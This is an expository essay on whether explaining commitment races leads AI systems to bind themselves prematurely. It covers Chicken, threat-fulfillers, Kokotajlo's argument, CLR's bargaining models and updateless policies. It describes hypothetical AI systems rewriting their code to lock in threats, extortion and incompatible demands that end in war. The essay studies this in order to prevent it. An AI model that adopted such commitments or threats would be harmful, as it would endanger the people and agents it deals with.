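# Whether analysing commitment races encourages premature AI commitments

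## What a commitment race is and why studying it might be harmful

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by binding itself to a demand or threat before the others do, although all of them would do better if everyone waited. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI safety researchers took it up because software might bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and they hope to prevent such races. But explaining the advantage of committing first may also persuade a developer, or an AI system trained on the explanation, to commit first.

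### The game of Chicken

Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or drive straight on. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

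Each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. Driving straight is better against someone who will swerve (1 rather than 0), and swerving is better against someone who will drive straight (−1 rather than −10). If A thinks that B will drive straight with probability p, swerving is worth −p to A on average, and driving straight is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. So driving straight is better on average only when p is below 0.1. The game is a standard test of brinkmanship, and *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses it as one of five games to compare language models.

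Now suppose that A throws the steering wheel out of the window while B is watching. A can only go straight, so B has to choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10. B swerves, and A gets 1. Losing the option to swerve helped A because it changed what B would do.

B could have used the same trick, so each driver wants to be first. But the trick works only if the other driver sees the wheel go while still able to steer. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, or on a dark road, neither learns of the other's move in time and they crash. This can happen even if neither driver is stupid. A driver who thought there was a one in twenty chance that the other would do the same could expect 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so going straight would be a good bet. If both drivers take that bet, they get −10 each.

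The two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except the crash, where they add up to −20. Going first only moves a gain from one driver to the other. As a pair, the drivers get nothing from the race except the risk of a crash, and both would be better off with a rule against removing the steering wheels.

### Commitments, threats and two forerunners

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says that an agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action so that it can't back out, or would lose something by doing so. The commitment is credible when other agents believe it will follow through. An agent can bind itself with a contract or a machine, or by changing its own values or its decision theory, the rule by which it chooses. A commitment is premature when an agent makes it earlier than would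 be best for all the agents if they could coordinate, and therefore with less knowledge than it might have had.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments from conditional ones, which depend on events or on what others do. It also distinguishes commitments that an agent makes alone from those that need the consent of several parties, such as legal contracts. Unconditional commitments that an agent makes alone may be the easiest to make, because the agent needs only some way of shaping its own options or incentives. Unfortunately, these are also the commitments that can win or lose a game of Chicken, as when a driver removes the steering wheel.

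These ideas are older than the discussion of AI commitments. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer who visibly binds himself to certain terms may get a better deal, since the other side must then accept those terms or get no deal. He also saw the danger that a bargainer might bind himself to terms the other side cannot accept.

Derek Parfit came closer to describing a commitment race in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He defines a threat as saying "I shall do X unless you do Y" when X would be worse for both people. If X would be worse only for the listener, it is a warning. He then imagines people who cannot deceive one another and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could benefit by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. Everyone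 would believe him, so he could demand the largest share of whatever they produce together, or make even worse demands. The others could protect themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, whom it is pointless to threaten.

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The other frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. The threat-fulfiller then forgets this for a moment, demands a coconut, is refused, and blows them both up. Parfit uses the story to argue that it can be rational to make oneself adopt a rule that is irrational to follow when the time comes. As in the crash on the dark road, each man had good reason to bind himself, and they die because one was not aware of the other's commitment when it mattered.

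### Kokotajlo's argument about AI

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) applied this line of thought to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He says others had been discussing the problem since 2009. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than philosophers usually do. These agents choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about.

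Kokotajlo calls such an agent a bully because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It is also a coward, because it gives in to a credible threat when the punishment would be worse than yielding. In ordinary life, concern for reputation keeps both habits in check, since a child who hands over his lunch money today can expect another demand tomorrow. That restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little.

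When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate to the other. An agent can be first in this sense without being first by the clock, because each learns about the other in its own order and gives in to whatever commitments it knows of when it chooses. To avoid giving in, an agent has to commit before it learns much about the other, which usually means before it has learned much about anything else. It could commit on many matters at once by going "updateless", which roughly means keeping to the plan that its early beliefs favoured, whatever it learns later. Kokotajlo grants that agents also have a reason to wait, because more thought makes for better commitments, but he expects the incentive to move first to make them commit much too soon. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns, the pot grows for as long as both leave it alone, and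 each does best by taking it just before the other would.

The disaster he has in mind is the pair of thrown-out steering wheels on a larger scale. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each rewrites itself to punish bullies heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why AI might be more prone to them, mostly to do with how bad people are at committing. A friend of Kokotajlo's, as a toddler, used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to it. An AI system could adopt a devastating policy, such as punishing a single offence for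 ever, by altering its code, and other agents might find its commitments easier to believe. Some AI systems would be harder to retaliate against than any human. Reputation might also restrain them less, partly because a sufficiently terrible threat outweighs it, and partly because they may not expect to live among powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. Kokotajlo adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially under anarchy, and that AI ought to be less prone to this than people are.

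These claims rest on argument alone, without a formal model or data. Kokotajlo described them as vaguely stated and weakly held, and he does not claim that disastrous commitments will happen by default, though by September 2020 he considered the problem among the most important to think about. Much of the argument depends on his assumptions about the agents. A bully gains nothing from a victim who never gives in, so there is less to gain from committing first when enough agents are stubborn. But stubbornness is itself a commitment, and it protects the victim only if the bully learns of it before making the threat.

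Hammond and colleagues, like Kokotajlo, support the view that machines could be unusually good at making commitments. They expect people to want AI systems that can make credible commitments, and they give good reasons for wanting them. An AI system could bind itself to erase private information, whereas a person cannot forget at will. They call the ability "dual-use" because it also serves extortion. Ransomware works better if the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's data on payment. A commitment to use force may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine. Their historical example is the Soviet system Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. It deterred because it was hard to stop, which also left little chance to call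 off a mistaken launch.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in April 2026, sets out CLR's plan for preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. The forum version, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes an AI counterpart of the crash on the dark road. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both bind their successors during that delay, the successors' demands will total 120% of the resource.

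### How the research could make things worse

If a reader takes from all this that the first to commit wins, the research may speed up the race that it was meant to prevent. For that to happen, four claims have to be true:

1. Analysis of commitment races reaches the people who design AI systems, or the systems themselves.
2. It makes early commitment look more attractive to them than it did before.
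3. The designers or the systems then commit earlier, or more crudely. (A crude commitment has few or badly chosen exceptions, such as "never accept less than 60%".)
4. These commitments cause more conflict than there would otherwise have been.

Any step between studying commitment races and making a premature commitment can fail to happen. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He had no means of binding himself to that resolution, and he is now glad he didn't. This is only one man's recollection, and he was moved by a concept from decision theory rather than an account of commitment races. Still, he thinks AI systems may be able to bind themselves in ways he could not.

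An early commitment also doesn't have to end in conflict. In Chicken, if one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other swerves, and the payoffs are 1 and −1. They crash only if the second driver has already made an incompatible commitment or refuses to yield on principle. And if a capable AI system would have worked out on its own the advantage of committing first, publishing the analysis has changed little.

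How a researcher treats the subject also affects whether studying it is harmful. Kokotajlo described the race and concluded that people should put much more thought into preventing bad commitments. A reader would have to ignore that conclusion to come away wanting to commit early, though some might.

Recommending a policy leaves the reader less to work out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that researchers develop algorithms for finding the best course of action to commit to, and a bully could use such algorithms as well as anyone else. A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), falls between description and advice. Its author thinks the race can be solved, but also writes that every non-suicidal participant knows the advantage of committing before reading others' commitments, since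 this protects it from threats. This fairly summarises why the race exists, but out of context it is an instruction to join in.

Training a system on such material could change what it does without anyone weighing an argument. DiGiovanni mentions that AI companies could take the simple step of adding good resources on safe Pareto improvements to training data. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. He wants AI systems to keep such options open. He also warns that interventions like this could have large and harmful side effects, but his example is that they might delay useful commitments for too long, whereas the worry here is about premature ones.

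Parts of the worry are therefore already in the literature. Kokotajlo comes close to the claim about attractiveness when he discusses the objection that an AI which falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and so be harmless. He hopes so but would not count on it, and he suggests looking for other arguments of that form which an AI might fall for. Hammond and colleagues want research that advances the good uses of commitment more than the bad ones, and admit that nobody can fully separate the two. They are concerned with the tools and do not ask how reading about the race affects a reader. DiGiovanni fears that AI systems or the humans overseeing them will lock in bad commitments by mistake. He also plans, for now, to keep a benchmark of AI reasoning about his subject inside CLR, because sharing it as a training target might advance conceptual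 reasoning in general. None of them argues that analysing commitment races itself causes earlier commitments and so leads to conflict.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has done initial work on testing whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. This work can help show how rash current models are. To find out whether analysis of commitment races makes them rasher, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without that analysis in its context.

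## How knowing about the race changes when an agent commits

An agent that learns about commitment races may decide that a counterpart which hasn't committed yet will soon do so, which is a reason to hurry. It may also decide that the counterpart has probably committed already, which is a reason to hold back, because a second commitment would cause a crash. Whether the agent commits earlier depends on which belief changes more.

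### A calculation with the Chicken payoffs

The following calculation is an illustration with invented probabilities. An agent is about to play Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, and it can throw out its steering wheel now or wait. Let c be the chance that the counterpart has already thrown out its own wheel. Otherwise the counterpart is undecided, and will swerve if it sees that the agent has committed. Let r be the chance that an undecided counterpart commits first if the agent waits. If neither commits, both swerve.

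An agent that commits now crashes with probability c and otherwise wins 1, so committing is worth (1 − c) − 10c on average. An agent that waits loses 1 if the counterpart was already bound, loses 1 if an undecided counterpart gets in first, and otherwise gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth −c − r(1 − c). Committing is better when

c < (1 + r) / (10 + r)

| c | r | Committing now | Waiting | Better choice |
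|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.12 | Wait |
| 0.12 | 1 | −0.32 | −1.00 | Commit |
| 0.25 | 1 | −1.75 | −1.00 | Wait |

Suppose the agent has never heard of commitment races and assumes that an undecided counterpart will stay undecided. With r at 0 the threshold is 0.10, so at c = 0.12 the agent waits. Then it reads that everyone has a reason to commit first, and becomes certain that the counterpart will do so. The threshold rises to about 0.18 and the agent commits. But if the same reading also persuades it that a quarter of counterparts have already committed, it goes back to waiting. Publicity can therefore bring commitments forward if it mainly makes agents fear being pre-empted, or hold them back if it mainly convinces agents that others have already committed.

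That fear affects the decision only when c is within a fairly narrow range. Whatever it thinks about r, an agent will commit if it puts c below 0.10 and wait if it puts c above 0.18. Between those values, a fairly small r may be enough to make it commit. At c = 0.12, for example, it commits once r passes about 0.23. If the loss from a crash is 100 instead of 10, the range runs only from 0.01 to about 0.02.

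The calculation is also biased against waiting, because in it an agent that waits never gets another chance to commit. If the agent were as likely as its counterpart to commit first later on, the possible gain and loss would cancel out and the threshold would return to 0.10. So the fear of being pre-empted should mostly affect agents that expect to be slower than their counterparts.

A bigger problem is that both agents may have read the same argument. If it persuades one agent to commit at c = 0.12, it will also persuade a counterpart that reasons the same way, and they crash. Each underestimated c because it didn't account for the argument's effect on the other. An agent that noticed this would raise its estimate of c and might wait.

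The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2020) find a similar split in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, which analyses a bargaining game where each player can challenge the status quo. In an earlier version, Baliga and Sjöström (2016) describe a challenge as a commitment to start a conflict unless the opponent makes a concession. When conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, each player becomes more inclined to challenge if the other is likely to, and economists call the players' actions strategic complements. Otherwise each becomes less inclined to, and the actions are strategic substitutes. On this account, news that others are becoming aggressive should speed up a race when conflict would do little harm and slow it down when conflict would be ruinous.

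Players won't necessarily avoid a conflict because it would be ruinous. The 2016 version also finds that players become more hawkish when conflict would be more damaging, because challenges become more profitable. This is presumably because an opponent with more to lose is more willing to concede. The Chicken calculation omits this effect because it assumes that an undecided counterpart always swerves.

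### Commitments that nobody can see yet

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Neither has to be reckless to do this, since each may have looked for a commitment by the other and found none. An agent can see only the commitments it has had time to verify. So c has to cover any commitment the counterpart made too recently for the agent to verify, as well as any the counterpart is about to make before seeing the agent's own.

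A delay of this kind makes hurrying dangerous even if neither agent demands more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two agents will commit to demanding 60% at a random moment in the next 100 days, unless it first verifies that the other has done so. If verification takes ten days, they collide when their chosen moments are less than ten days apart, which has a 19% chance of happening. Now suppose that both read about commitment races and decide to act within 20 days. Their demands are unchanged, but the chance of a collision rises to 75%. If verification took one day instead of ten, that chance would be about 10%.

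An agent could promise to drop its demand if it clashed with another agent's, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the other agent might exploit this promise by demanding more.

### How often mutual commitment ends in conflict

So far c, the chance of meeting a committed counterpart, has been an assumption. In a model that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published in 2008, it depends on both sides' choices about whether to commit. Two negotiators divide a surplus, and each can either commit to a demand at a small cost or stay flexible. If only one commits, it gets what it demanded and the other gets the rest. If both commit to incompatible demands, they both get nothing. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus in some default way.

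Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains why these negotiators never commit to a moderate demand. If the default is an equal split, committing to half or less is pointless, because commitment has a drawback and a negotiator who stays flexible would get that much anyway. So anyone who commits will demand more than half, and any two commitments will be incompatible.

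A demand for 70% gets 70% from a flexible counterpart and nothing from a committed one. A negotiator could instead demand everything 70% of the time and stay flexible the other 30%. Against a flexible counterpart, this gets 85% on average (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50). Against a committed counterpart it does no worse, and it avoids some of the penalty for committing. The same argument applies to every demand short of 100%, so the only sensible options are to demand everything or stay flexible.

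If commitments never fail, the model has three possible outcomes. Either negotiator may take the whole surplus while the other stays flexible, or both may choose at random whether to commit, with a high chance of conflict. In the random case, if commitment costs 1% of the surplus and the default is an equal split, each has to commit 98% of the time to keep the other indifferent between committing and staying flexible. They then clash about 96% of the time, and each ends up with 1% of the surplus on average.

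If an attempt to commit succeeds only with some probability q, there is instead a single outcome, in which both negotiators try to take everything and conflict occurs with probability q². Conflict then occurs 81% of the time if attempts succeed 90% of the time, and 25% of the time if they succeed half the time. A negotiator who knows that the other is trying to commit still has a reason to try, because the other's attempt may fail.

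In this model, unlike in Chicken, knowing that the counterpart is trying to commit does not deter a negotiator from committing, because clashing and giving in to someone who demands everything both leave the negotiator with nothing. In Chicken, crashing is ten times worse than swerving. The wars that Kokotajlo fears look more like Chicken, but a dispute in which the worst outcome is losing a deal looks more like Ellingsen and Miettinen's game. In such disputes, a general belief that everyone is racing could do a lot of damage.

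Other assumptions give milder results. Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025) notes that when negotiators can back down at a cost everyone knows, the theory typically predicts an efficient outcome in which commitment affects only each side's share. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments decay at random moments. The negotiators still begin with incompatible demands, but they agree once one commitment has decayed, and faster decay leads to more equal terms. If an AI system altered its own code to make a demand permanent, decay would not release it from that demand.

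Pei's own contribution is to have the same two players bargain repeatedly, with each division becoming the default for the next round, so a player who gives way in one round starts the next from a worse position. Pei proves that if the players are patient and commitment costs are low, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every round and almost nothing is wasted. Each player must still occasionally demand everything. Otherwise the other would stay flexible to save the cost of committing, which would give the first player a reason to demand everything. Players could reach these equilibria but need not, and the equilibria depend on a long relationship, which two AI systems would not have if they settled one enormous dispute and never bargained again.

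### What people do in experiments

People commit much less aggressively than the models predict. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, a proposer and a responder divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making an offer. A responder who cared only about money should have insisted on 10 euros, but most asked for about half. When both players could commit at the same time, without knowing the other's choice, they stayed even closer to an equal split. In the later rounds of both versions, players lost almost no money, while players who could not commit kept losing some through rejected offers.

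Earlier experiments found similar restraint. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, describes one by Fershtman and Gneezy in which a responder could hire a delegate and choose how to pay her. No responder chose the most profitable contract, which would have paid the delegate only for bringing back the largest possible share. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a theory that commitment by one side makes agreement less likely when each side's costs are private. They found no statistically significant effect once they allowed for motives other than money.

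Swope, Cadigan and Schmitt (2014) found in *That's my final offer!* that proposers could use commitment to increase their own earnings, especially when one proposer had to deal with several others who might hold out.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain their results. AI systems trained on human writing may have picked up some of both, but neither would restrain an agent that cared only about its share. The players also had an obvious equal split, which made it easy to choose compatible demands without talking.

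There is less evidence on whether people become more careful when they learn that the other side has committed. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose similar commitments whether or not they knew about the proposer's commitment. According to the Chicken calculation, a rise in c should have made them less willing to commit.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) placed bargainers with fixed demands among their subjects, and the subjects began to imitate them. Telling people that some of their counterparts won't budge may therefore lead them to pretend that they won't either. If AI systems can verify each other's commitments, pretending won't be enough, and an imitator would have to actually bind itself.

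### Choosing what to see

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) lets agents choose what information to take in, whereas in most of these models they have to take whatever the game gives them. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource, which might be computing power or the instructions for a successor that they train together. Each eventually commits to a program, which is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. Bargaining begins at time T, when each knows which program the other has committed to. It ends when they agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands. If their demands are incompatible, each does what it planned to do without a deal, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a fight.

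Before T, an agent has three kinds of move:

- It can commit to limits on the program it will use. It might rule out accepting less than 50%, adopt a particular decision theory or hand its decisions to a successor. The other agent may take a while to learn of this.
- It can open or close a channel, such as a server that both agents trust, through which it learns what the other has committed to.
- It can prepare, by thinking or by developing better ways to commit.

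In this model, an agent can commit early without making a rigid demand. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise she insists on at least half, and fights if they disagree. An agent can also commit to a little at first and decide the rest once it knows more.

DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other or that they reach an equilibrium, so the model better fits agents that have just read something alarming about commitment races. DiGiovanni also deliberately simplifies the model. All commitments are fully credible, there is no private information, and concern for reputation plays no direct part because only two agents interact. The model also leaves out the choices of human developers, who may be the first to act on the research.

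In the Chicken example, Alice might want an open channel so that she can check whether Bob has committed. If she could then bind herself instantly, her expected payoff at c = 0.12 would be 0.76, compared with −0.32 for committing blind. But if Bob knows that she checks first and gives way when he has committed, he will have a strong reason to commit before she looks, and 0.12 will be far too low an estimate of c.

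So Alice may prefer to close the channel through which Bob's commitments could influence her. DiGiovanni imagines that she wants to follow a sophisticated program but can't credibly commit to it yet. In the meantime, Bob might commit to high demands, but only if he expects this to influence her. By closing the channel until she can commit, she can try to show him that it won't. She may also have to be careful about thinking, since she could learn things she would be better off not knowing by working out what Bob is likely to do.

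This suggests an objection to the idea of a race. If an agent can blindfold itself, its counterpart gains nothing by committing first. A driver who throws out the steering wheel in front of a blindfolded opponent loses the ability to swerve without influencing what the opponent does. If both drivers wear blindfolds, and both know it, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. They are back in ordinary Chicken, where each does equally well by swerving or driving straight if the other drives straight one time in ten. If both drive straight at that rate, they crash in one game out of a hundred on average.

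Poulsen tested this kind of blindfold on students in Copenhagen. Players A and B each demanded a share of 100 points, and got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. A demanded first, but B could decide beforehand not to see A's demand. When A knew that B had refused to look, both usually asked for 50, and they agreed 93% of the time. When A knew that B would look, A asked for 63 on average, and they agreed only 76% of the time. Refusing to look raised B's average earnings from about 31 points to 46 without reducing A's.

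In another version, A wasn't told what B had decided. A asked for about 60 on average whatever B did. When B refused to look, it usually asked for about half, and together they earned only 45 of the 100 points, so refusing to look without A knowing was as dangerous as making a hidden commitment.

So the objection works only if the counterpart learns of the blindfold before committing. Otherwise the blindfolded agent may run into a commitment that it could have seen and avoided. A blindfold is also a kind of commitment, since the agent binds itself to act on what it believes now. An agent that refuses to learn about its counterpart is trying to stay first in the sense used in *The Commitment Races problem*, which doesn't depend on clock time. Blindfolds can therefore remove the advantage of throwing out the wheel, but agents would still race to be the first to stop learning about each other.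 DiGiovanni warns that Bob might close his channel too, for the same reason as Alice, and then neither would learn of the other's commitments until it was too late.

Poulsen's players took time to learn the benefit of not looking. More than 60% of the Bs chose to look in the first of 15 rounds, but fewer than 15% did by the end. If people need a dozen rounds to discover that knowing less can help them, a written explanation could plausibly lead them to adopt such moves sooner. That would have been good in this experiment, because the pairs in which B visibly refused to look earned more in total.

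### Becoming an agent that nobody can bully

Kokotajlo has argued that understanding the race also gives an agent a reason to change itself so that it no longer gets caught in it. In his account, narrow consequentialists attract threats once others know what they are like, so such an agent might, for example, adopt a rule against letting itself be exploited. He also doubts that realistic agents will start out this way unless somebody builds them to, since evolution or learning will probably have given them some defences.

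Expecting such defences weakens the motive to bully. An agent that makes brutal demands of counterparts that won't give in will waste resources and get into many fights, and the others may gang up on it. We can use the Chicken payoffs to estimate roughly how many resistant counterparts it would take to make waiting better than committing. Suppose nobody has committed yet, and a fraction s of counterparts will neither threaten anyone nor yield to a threat, while the rest behave as before. Committing is then worth (1 − s) − 10s and waiting is worth −r(1 − s), so committing is better only when s is below (1 + r)/(11 + r). Even an agent that is certain to be pre-empted by every ordinary counterpart (r = 1) does better to wait if more than one counterpart in six is resistant.

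A reader who learns only that the first to commit wins has a reason to hurry. That reason is much weaker if the reader also learns that committing first fails against stubborn agents, and that many agents will have become stubborn. This is probably the best argument that explaining commitment races could do some good.

Kokotajlo is hopeful about this but not sure. Many standard accounts of rationality are consequentialist in his narrow sense, and somebody might build an AI system to follow one. Or a system might learn to reason this way because it works well enough in training, and already be in a commitment race by the time it can change itself. And a bully that committed early, assuming its victims would give in, will carry out its threats no matter how resistant they have become.

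Becoming resistant to bullying does not remove the pressure to act early. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent has the same incentive to be first with a defensive commitment as with an aggressive one, because it wants others to take its resistance into account before they decide what to demand. Understanding the race might therefore make agents less inclined to bully but still make them commit sooner. In his original example, two AGIs went to war over rules they had adopted against bullying.

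## How recommending updateless policies could bring commitments forward

An agent that wants others to know it resists bullying can't list in advance every threat it may meet. Some decision theorists recommend a more general approach, called an updateless policy. The agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it learns some piece of information, and then follows that policy whatever it learns later. This advice brings commitments forward if it persuades an agent to fix its policy while it still knows little. Whether that happens depends on how much the agent has to decide when it takes the advice.

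### Counterfactual mugging

The usual argument for updateless policies uses a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A man who is good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000, provided he predicts she would have paid on heads.

Suppose the coin lands heads. The player gains nothing by paying now, and the best-known decision theories tell her to refuse, though before the toss they would have told her to bind herself to pay. If the man predicts perfectly, a player who pays on heads can expect 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, compared with nothing for a player who refuses. An updateless player pays without having promised anything, because she follows the plan that her prior favoured. With these sums, paying is the better plan as long as the man is right more than 55% of the time.

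Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains the player's change of mind as a change in what she cares about. Before the toss, she cares about what happens on both heads and tails. Once she sees heads, she stops caring about tails, so she abandons a plan that would have served her well on average.

Soto doesn't expect anyone to play this game, but he thinks conflicts between agents often have the same structure. In Chicken, a driver who is known to give way gives opponents a reason to drive straight. If opponents can foresee her plan and most of them would give way to it, she does better on average by planning to drive straight even when the other driver does too. When she meets an opponent who hasn't given way, driving on is like paying the $100, because it hurts her on that occasion and she does it because the plan looked good beforehand.

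### Many commitments from one day's beliefs

An ordinary commitment, such as "never accept less than 60%", covers one kind of dispute, while an updateless policy covers everything the agent might ever observe. Even if only ten yes-or-no facts mattered, the policy would have to cover 1,024 combinations of them. The agent can commit to such a policy without writing out each case by adopting the rule "do what my prior recommends", since the prior then determines what it does in every case.

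All of those answers share the prior's mistakes. Kokotajlo points out that the same updateless agent can be both a bully and a coward, depending on what it believed when it went updateless. Its best plan was to make demands and punish refusals if it believed others would examine its policy and give in, and to yield to any agents it believed had already committed to demands of their own. Later evidence changes what it does only in ways that it judged best under its prior.

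The nearest thing to a real case is in *The Commitment Races problem*, where Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless. A recommendation from decision theory had made him want to commit at once. Asked what would have gone wrong if he had been able to bind himself, he said that every version he knew of would probably have led him into some disastrous behaviour. He wasn't sure of this and had no clear example, only a feeling of unease. He also said that thinking about commitment races had later made him more sceptical of commitments, including ones that seem good.

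### The trade-off between learning and influence

Soto argues that, for each thing an agent could learn, it has to choose between the benefits of knowing it and the influence it keeps by not acting on it. He replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi, so that the player is asked to pay if the digit is, say, even and may be rewarded if it is odd. This gives a player who hasn't calculated the digit a reason not to. If she finds out that it is even and lets this affect her choice, she will refuse to pay. Someone who can predict that refusal would not have rewarded her if the digit had been odd. But learning mathematics is useful for many other purposes, most of which she can't foresee.

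Soto argues that the agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If her way of deciding depends on all the facts, she has already lost the influence she wanted to keep. If it doesn't, she is simply being updateless. She could escape the problem if she knew exactly which situations were coming. For example, she could plan to calculate the digit if a quiz-show host asked for it, give her answer and then forget it. But real agents seldom know their future that well.

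In Chicken, even a little thought about the other driver's incentives may suggest that the driver will be aggressive. An agent that would swerve if it reached that conclusion may prefer not to reach it. Soto imagines such an agent with only vague opinions about its opponent. It notices that more thinking might reveal something it would regret knowing, so it presses the commitment button. He says that an agent that has thought about commitment races for three seconds has a poor idea of what it might be leaving out.

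This agent hurries to commit because it has heard of commitment races. It would have kept thinking if it had never heard of them, and if it had thought about them for longer, it might have noticed that its opponent had the same reason to commit. An agent that believes its opponent reasons much as it does also has a reason to keep thinking, because if it stops early, its opponent probably will too. So knowing a little about commitment races may be more dangerous than knowing nothing about them or having studied them at length.

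Soto doesn't know how common such hasty agents would be. He sees reasons to expect that most strategic thinking is safe, and that other intelligent agents will notice this before they panic. He worries that an agent might come across the idea of a race early, while it still has strange opinions on important subjects. He compares strong updatelessness to a very large bet on the prior being right. Gamblers who limit their stakes tend to last longer than those who always maximise their expected winnings, and agents that respond to what they learn might similarly outlast updateless ones. But others might exploit these responsive agents until they had little left.

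*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, gave advice that would suit the hasty agent. Its solution originally relied on the claim that an agent can easily resist the other side's influence by not simulating the other side until after committing. Four days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The author still hopes that the solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. The correction would have come too late for an AI system that had accepted the first version and already bound itself, though a human reader could still have used it.

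### A possibility that Alice had missed

A prior can be wrong because it gives a possibility too low a probability or because it leaves one out altogether. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) try to address the second problem in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They fear that early AGIs in a commitment race might become updateless before they have conceived of some important possibilities. They illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, who moves first but knows in advance how Alice will respond to each move.

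A normal predictor uses this knowledge, daring (driving straight) if Alice would swerve on seeing it dare and swerving if she would dare regardless. Some predictors may always dare, whatever Alice's policy is. The payoffs are the same as earlier, except that Alice gets 0 instead of 1 when she dares and the predictor swerves. The table shows what she gets from each policy.

| | Normal predictor | Predictor that always dares |
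|---|---|---|
| Alice always dares | 0 | −10 |
| Alice swerves if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 |

Let p be the chance that Alice meets a predictor that always dares. Always daring is then worth −10p on average, and being ready to swerve is worth −1, so Alice should be ready to swerve if p is above 1/10. With the earlier payoffs, the threshold would be about 0.18, the same as for an agent that was certain to be pre-empted.

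Suppose first that Alice knows about both kinds of predictor and gives a 5% probability to the kind that always dares. Her best policy is always to dare, which loses her 0.5 on average. If the predictor then dares, Alice can infer that it is the kind that always does, because a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. If she is updateless, she dares anyway and gets −10. She knows that she is about to crash, just as the player in counterfactual mugging knows that the coin has landed heads.

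Now suppose Alice has never thought of a predictor that always dares. She goes updateless with a plan to dare, expecting every predictor to swerve. Then one dares, and she realises what she had missed. The predictor might have misjudged her, or it might have committed itself because of an idea of fairness she hadn't thought of, so it needn't be crazy, although Macé and colleagues call it that.

If Alice is closed-mindedly updateless, she ignores the new possibility and follows her original plan. If she is open-mindedly updateless, she asks what prior she ought to have had at the start, had she thought of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the best plan by that prior, among those that fit what she has already done. If she decides that she should have given each kind of predictor an even chance, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. (Macé and colleagues call the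 even split unrealistic and use it only as an illustration.)

Open-minded Alice revises her prior when she thinks of a new kind of predictor, but unlike an ordinary learner, she doesn't count the predictor's daring as evidence about which kind it is. If she decides that she should have given the new kind only 5%, she will still dare, and she will crash. So open-mindedness can correct for a possibility she left out of her prior, but not for a probability that she considered and set too low.

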